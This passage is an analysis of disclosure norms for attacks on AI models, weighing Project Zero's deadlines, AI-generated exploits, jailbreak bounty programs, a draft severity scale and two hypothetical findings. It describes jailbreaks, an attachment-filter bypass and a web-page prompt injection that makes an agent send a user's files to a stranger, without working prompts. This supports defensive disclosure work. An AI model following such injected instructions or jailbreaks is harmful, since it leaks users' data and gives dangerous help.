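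Project Zero argued that publishing an unpatched flaw makes little difference to users' safety in the short run. Its reports usually describe one flaw in a chain, and turning that flaw into a reliable attack takes a lot of further work. Anyone with the skill to do that work could usually find another flaw to exploit instead. The argument was reasonable in 2019, but it depends on exploits being difficult to write.

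### From patch to exploit

Language models have made exploits easier to write. In April 2025, the security researcher Matthew Keeley had GPT-4 compare the patched and unpatched code of an SSH server, a program that lets people log in to a computer remotely. With the model's help, Keeley had a working exploit before anyone had published one.

Open-source projects usually post a fix in their public code before they ship the update to users. In Schoen's data, this gap averaged 21 days for Firefox and 61 for WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned fixes of this kind into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 per exploit. An attacker with that much money can work from the vendor's fix and no longer needs the researcher's report.

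Criminals are using the same approach. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework Google discovered that was designed to analyze patches and generate exploits from them. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) also found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

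*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from a venture capital firm that draws on a report by the security company GreyNoise, describes the most detailed case. At the end of August 2026, one person set a few hundred AI agents to work on two print-management server flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents wrote the exploits and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The campaign compromised 395 organizations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap model with public weights, so no company could close the attacker's account.

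*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives this speed as the reason for Project Zero's latest change. The team now assumes, as a reasonable if imperfect model, that an exploit exists as soon as a patch is released. It had allowed the extra 30 days on the assumption that attackers would stay ignorant of the flaw while users updated, but Silvanovich argues that the delay now mainly gives users a false sense of secrecy. Attackers are also now more likely to find the same flaw independently before the vendor fixes it, which is an argument for shortening the 90 days as well.

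A 30-day limit would make many flaws public before a patch was available if vendors were no faster than in 2021, when the average fix took 52 days. Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate cut could expose users this way, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Project Zero is therefore lowering the limit in steps. Whether vendors can keep up will depend partly on how much of the fixing they can automate.

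Even a vague warning may now give attackers too much information. When Project Zero began announcing its reports early, it named the product but gave no technical details, and Willis (2025) called the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Thirteen months later, the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that AI agents could locate an unpatched flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes his conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they handle security problems. Project Zero reveals less than a rough idea of the flaw, so Madhavapeddy's experience doesn't prove Willis wrong, but the gap between what Project Zero announces and what attackers need is now much smaller.

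### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

AI researchers have often borrowed their views on publication from computer security. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe object to this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argue that publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have found it anyway. It helps defenders only if a good countermeasure exists, somebody has the resources to find it, and it can reach the people at risk.

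Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that disclosure often favors defenders in software, but that nobody should assume the same for AI research. A software vulnerability usually has a vendor who can write a patch and deliver it cheaply over the internet. Many other dangers have no equivalent fix. If a paper makes it easier to produce convincing fake text, for example, the target is people's trust in what they read, which no vendor can restore with an update.

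Their warning covers every kind of AI research that someone might misuse. A jailbreak or a prompt injection is closer to a software vulnerability than fake text is, because it targets a particular system whose developer can respond. How far the comparison holds depends on what that response can achieve.

### How models differ from software

A correct patch removes the bug, so that exploit no longer works however often an attacker tries it, whereas training a model or adding a filter usually only lowers the attack success rate. Not every patch is correct, and Project Zero has seen some that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw.

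The formula from the honeypot study helps show the difference if we replace n(1 − θ), the chance that a random computer is vulnerable, with the chance that a single attempt on a model succeeds. Suppose each attempt costs one cent and a jailbreak works half the time, so a success costs two cents. The best result in Peng and colleagues' test of rapid response, a 240-fold reduction in the success rate, would raise that price to $4.80. A 15-fold reduction would raise it to 30 cents. Neither price would stop anyone, so the developer has to make attempts harder in some other way, such as by closing accounts, which does little against prompt injection.

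One technique may also work on models from many companies, as Inception did on the eight services in the CERT Coordination Center's notice. Software has a similar problem when many products share a component. Willis describes how a fix for a chip or driver can sit unused because phone makers haven't yet built it into their own updates. But those phone makers can all use the same fix, whereas AI developers can share examples of an attack but must each train their own model or filter and check for false positives. Publication helps because it reaches small developers whom nobody thought to warn, but it also exposes the customers of whichever company responds last.

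Hosted models have a large advantage over ordinary software because the developer runs the only copy. One update protects every user at once, taking θ from zero to one without anyone installing anything. Attackers also have no patch to study. GLM 5.3 could work from Firefox's public fixes, but someone attacking a hosted model can only send more prompts and observe the results. The speed-up that led Project Zero to shorten its deadlines therefore matters much less for hosted models, although messages that a filter has blocked a request still reveal some of the information a patch would.

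A company that can update a model centrally may still not do it, and the fix may not last. A software patch normally carries over to later versions, but a fix to a model can disappear in the next model or never reach an older one that is still on sale, as with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Released weights are at the other extreme, because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall the copies or make anyone replace them. An attack that works on a copy today will still work on it in ten years. Unpatched software has the same weakness, but many programs update themselves by default.

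The risk of publishing an attack depends on who is attacking whom. Someone who runs a downloaded model and wants harmful answers from it can often train away its refusals, so a published jailbreak gives that person little they couldn't already get. Shevlane and Dafoe make this point about knowledge that attackers would have anyway. A published prompt injection is more dangerous because attackers can use it to harm other people who run the same model in their agents. Those people stay exposed until they change the model or limit what the agent can do, and the developer may have no way to tell them about the attack.

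## Publication norms for attacks on AI models

People who find attacks on AI models have no shared rules for disclosing them, whereas someone who finds a security flaw in a web browser can usually look up where to report it and roughly how long the vendor will get to fix it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe researchers who disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, and whether to release findings, methods or prompts at all. Their evidence came from informal conversations with colleagues who test AI systems, but practice since then has been just as mixed.

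### What people do with a finding

The most open choice is to release everything, including the code. Zou and colleagues did this with their GCG attack in 2023, which helped both researchers testing defenses and people trying to misuse chatbots. Three years later, the coding agents in *Claudini* were still building on GCG and other published attacks.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their automated attack but argue that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous". Without strong public tests, they write, developers will deploy defenses that only look robust, and real attackers will be the first to find the weaknesses. Their success against defenses that had looked nearly perfect supports this argument. But it is a better argument for publishing testing methods than for publishing individual prompts. Nasr and colleagues describe their methods at length and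 print examples of successful inputs, several of them cut short, either for safety or to save space.

Withholding an attack's code also makes testing harder for developers. A developer who can't rerun the attack, as happened to Google DeepMind in 2026, has to build an equally strong one or settle for a weaker test.

Many researchers use coordinated disclosure, telling the developers first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay, as the CERT Coordination Center did with Inception. The delay protects users only if the developers act during that time.

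Researchers can also describe an attack without publishing a working prompt. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, did this with a universal jailbreak that grew out of a tool for generating training data in September 2025. In tests on 23 models, the nine most vulnerable gave complete answers to 84–100% of dangerous requests. Barton-Cooper published the results and named the general techniques, which were already public, but shared the working template only with affected companies. By then, Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, had independently posted a similarly disguised prompt that worked on GPT-5.2.

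Pliny has also posted jailbreaks almost as soon as a model came out. Dataconomy (2025) describes one for GPT-OSS, a pair of models that OpenAI released for download in August 2025. The company had just opened a $500,000 challenge for reporting new risks in those models, and posting in public probably made Pliny ineligible. An immediate post warns users, earns the finder credit and makes the problem hard for the company to ignore, but it also gives everyone the prompt while it still works. Sharing the prompt matters less with downloadable models, because a determined user can remove their refusals anyway.

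### Where a jailbreak report can go

Private bounty programs pay for findings and keep them secret. The secrecy keeps others from copying an attack before developers fix it, and the money gives people a reason not to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object to how the programs work in practice. Both have tried to report jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers.

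They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run programs for jailbreaks that elicit answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already resolved. It is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty program, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to report a flaw, possibly without pay.

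Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept keeping an attack secret until it is fixed, but think that permanent secrecy mostly protects the company's reputation. They are largely right, because without published accounts, outsiders can't count the jailbreaks reported to the company or measure how long it took to fix them. There is a better case for keeping the exact prompts secret, since an old prompt can start working again, as Inception reportedly did on Claude.

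Anthropic's newer channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking is more permissive. Anyone can submit without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, though the channel pays nothing. Anthropic opened it after the model was suspended. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to outside pressure, since weapons jailbreaks are no less dangerous than hacking ones.

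Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Later Grok models resisted the jailbreak much better, but it is unclear whether the report led to this.

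Google argues that a disclosure program is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Experiments with rapid response partly support them, since a retrained filter lowers the success rate of jailbreaks but doesn't stop them all. A company still has to receive examples before it can train a filter on them.

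Companies may also have a legal reason to avoid receiving reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could help plaintiffs prove negligence. This could explain some of the companies' silence, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that it does.

### Safe harbor for researchers

People who probe a model for harmful answers usually break the company's terms of service. The company can then sue them or end the research by closing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers lost accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Others chose milder topics to avoid trouble, or shared their results only with close contacts.

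In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a legal safe harbor that would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's disclosure policy. They also asked for a technical safe harbor that would keep those researchers' accounts from being suspended. Because attackers could pretend to be researchers, the group suggested that companies either let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

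More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. People who test ordinary software already have similar protection, including voluntary promises from companies and Justice Department guidance against prosecuting good-faith research. At the time of the brief, company policies still barred researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security.

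A safe harbor would make private reporting less risky, since anyone who reports an attack currently also admits to breaking the rules. It wouldn't require the company to fix anything or to let the researcher publish.

### One report for many developers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, proposed sharing flaw reports across companies. Myers, writing for Stanford, reported that the team planned a website for standardized flaw reports and was looking for partners to try out a Disclosure Coordination Center. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, supported the proposal. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets note that methods for managing software vulnerabilities could be adapted to AI.

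One technique often works on many companies' models, so reporting it to each company separately wastes time. 0DIN (2026), a bounty program for AI jailbreaks, lists models from ten companies as affected by a single jailbreak, which it rated low in severity. It gives the disclosure date as July 21, 2025 and the publication date as April 6, 2026, 259 days later. That is almost three times Project Zero's 90-day limit.

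Longpre's team released a first version of the shared system, FLARE-AI, on July 1, 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that a user files one report and FLARE-AI sends it to everyone who needs it. At launch it was still a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), examines 12 existing reporting systems and describes researchers who don't know what to report or where, and recipients who rarely pass reports on.

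FLARE-AI routes some reports to the CERT Coordination Center. Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts the center, says its experts will review these reports and arrange disclosure with affected companies where warranted. They can also give a flaw a number in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. That would make a case like Inception easier to follow, although a flaw recorded in the catalog has not necessarily been fixed.

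Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would grade every report against one standard, notify all affected companies and the relevant governments at once, and keep the report confidential long enough to allow a fix. It would also pay finders from a fund supplied by the companies, and publish how long each fix took. The plan would depend on companies joining voluntarily, and some have shown little interest in receiving reports. A central store of working jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for thieves.

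### The draft severity scale

Companies and governments also need a way to decide which reports are urgent. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an "early draft" in July 2026 and asked for comments. The framework covers only hacking and rates jailbreaks on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below.

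| Factor | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort a working attack takes | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public |

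A jailbreak that provides no capability gain gets a CJS-0 rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find the Log4Shell flaw. This would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

For other jailbreaks, the four scores add up to a minimum severity level. Reviewers can raise this level, for example if the company has no fix in sight, but they can't lower it. This is sensible, but it means a severe rating can be a reason for either more urgency or more secrecy. The draft sets no deadline for fixing a jailbreak and no date when its finder may publish. Publishing a jailbreak also raises its discoverability score, which makes it more severe on this scale.

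None of the four factors counts how many companies' models the jailbreak affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival score that does:

$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.3\,R + 0.3\,D)$$

V is the share of tested companies that the jailbreak affects, and M is the share of tested models that it affects. R reflects how many subjects it works on, and D reflects how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every company's models gets 4 of the 10 points for that alone.

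Anthropic was already using the draft's vocabulary in September. It has also promised, regardless of whether the draft is finalized, to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them, watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the framework but want a standard that no single company controls, because a company that rates jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to understate their severity.

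### A precedent from cryptography

AI companies now have to decide what to publish about weaknesses that their own models find. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They withheld the methods and the exact discovery dates, restricted access to the findings, and consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

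Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, but the weaknesses announced in December do, and replacing vulnerable cryptography is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

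The December announcement gave people enough information to start protecting themselves without explaining the attack. But outside cryptographers can't check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. Secrecy may not last, since a third laboratory could find what two already have. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to continue the research and speed up the replacement, but it doesn't require publishing the methods first.

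### When publication does less harm

Whether to publish at once or report privately depends on how quickly each choice leads to a fix, and on how much damage attackers do in the meantime. Suppose that attackers do d worth of damage per day once an attack is public, and r times as much while it is still secret. If the fix takes T days after publication and P days after a private report, publishing at once does less damage when:

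$$d\,T < r\,d\,P, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{T}{P} < r$$

The value of r ranges from 0, if no attacker knows the technique, to 1, if everyone who would use it already has it. In the software data from Arora and colleagues, publicity made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment, which would put T/P at about 0.4. Publishing at once is then better only if r is above 0.4, meaning that secret attackers already do more than 40% as much damage as attackers would after publication. That should be rare for a new attack, so developers should normally get some notice.

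This assumes that the developer acts on the report. If the company ignores it, P grows without limit and even a small r favors publishing, which is why private reports need a deadline. The formula also leaves out what other researchers learn from a publication. Even with those gaps, it supports different rules for different findings:

| Finding | Who hears first | What to publish, and when |
|---|---|---|
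| Little harm | The developer, on the same day | Everything, immediately |
| Serious harm, quick fix possible | Every affected developer | The method and success rates, after the fix or 30 days |
| Serious harm, no fix in sight | Developers and independent testers | A warning and precautions immediately, but the method only if attackers have it or most users have protected themselves |

The more harm a published attack could do, the more caution is worthwhile. Researchers can avoid much of the risk by demonstrating the attack on a harmless target, as Kim and colleagues did by treating the word "purple" as the forbidden output. If an attack can only be demonstrated with a dangerous request, they should keep the working prompts private even after the fix, in case the fix later fails.

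A 30-day publication deadline would be too short for many software products, but it is realistic for a filter on a hosted model, as Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier showed. The finder should check that reworded versions of the attack also fail before anyone calls the problem fixed. A developer that needs to redesign the product could get more time if it can show progress.

If no fix is possible, publicity can't speed one up, so T and P are equal and publishing the method does more damage for any r below 1. Warning people which product to avoid or which feature to turn off can still reduce the damage.

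When an attack works on several companies' models, those companies should all get the report on the same day, with the same deadline. Otherwise the slowest company decides when everyone else's customers can hear about the problem. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so the finder should be ready to publish a warning early. If each of eight companies has a 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak is about 15%.

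A higher chance of rediscovery raises r, which shortens every delay. Many jailbreaks are very likely to be rediscovered. Gleave's group combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in each of two leading models, though none in two others. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal hacking jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research. Criminals may be slower than professional testers, but someone who finds a jailbreak shouldn't assume that criminals will need months to find it too.

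### Two invented findings

Suppose a researcher discovers that three companies' chatbots use the same program to read attachments, and that their filters check a user's message but not the attached file. A request for help with a chemical weapon gets through if it is in the file. The companies can fix this by also running their filters on the text extracted from the file.

The three companies would need 12 days to fix the problem after a private report, or four if the attack were public. Publishing immediately would therefore do less damage only if secret attackers were already doing more than a third of the damage the public would do. Some people have probably tried attachments, but few of them want a chemical weapon, so the researcher should report privately to all three companies. After they respond, the researcher should test other file types and wordings, then publish the method when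 the last company has fixed the problem or on day 30, whichever comes first.

The deadline is the hardest part of this verdict to defend. If one company hasn't acted by day 30, publication would show people who want a weapon how to get help, and a single success could outweigh the benefit of hurrying the company. The researcher could reduce that risk by announcing that the company has left a serious jailbreak open, then withholding the method for two more weeks. Waiting indefinitely would be worse, because the trick is simple enough for others to find and the company would have no reason to hurry.

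Suppose another researcher spends four months developing a prompt injection against a popular downloadable model. A web page containing the injection makes an agent send its user's private files to a stranger. Extra training and filters barely reduce the attack's success rate, and thousands of companies run copies of the model that the developer can't update.

This researcher should publish a warning immediately. It should name the model, explain what an attacker could steal, and advise companies not to let an agent send files after it has read outside pages. The researcher should give the full method to the developer and a few independent testers so they can confirm the warning. The researcher should review the decision to withhold the method from the public every few months, and publish it if attackers start using it or once most companies have restricted their agents.

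Nasr and colleagues' argument for openness counts heavily against this. Companies may ignore a warning they can't test, and others may buy defenses whose makers never had access to the real attack. Security researchers do sometimes publish flaws that nobody can patch. In June 2026, a group called Paradigm Shift released an exploit for a hardware flaw in iPhones, as TechSpot reported in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026).

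Giving more testers access would answer part of the objection but risk more leaks. It wouldn't help if the warning itself revealed too much, as even a vague warning about a software flaw now can. Before publishing the warning, the researcher should therefore give its text to a coding agent and see whether the agent can reconstruct the attack. If the agent succeeds within a few days, withholding the method would protect almost nobody, and the researcher should publish the method with the warning so that defenders can use it too.
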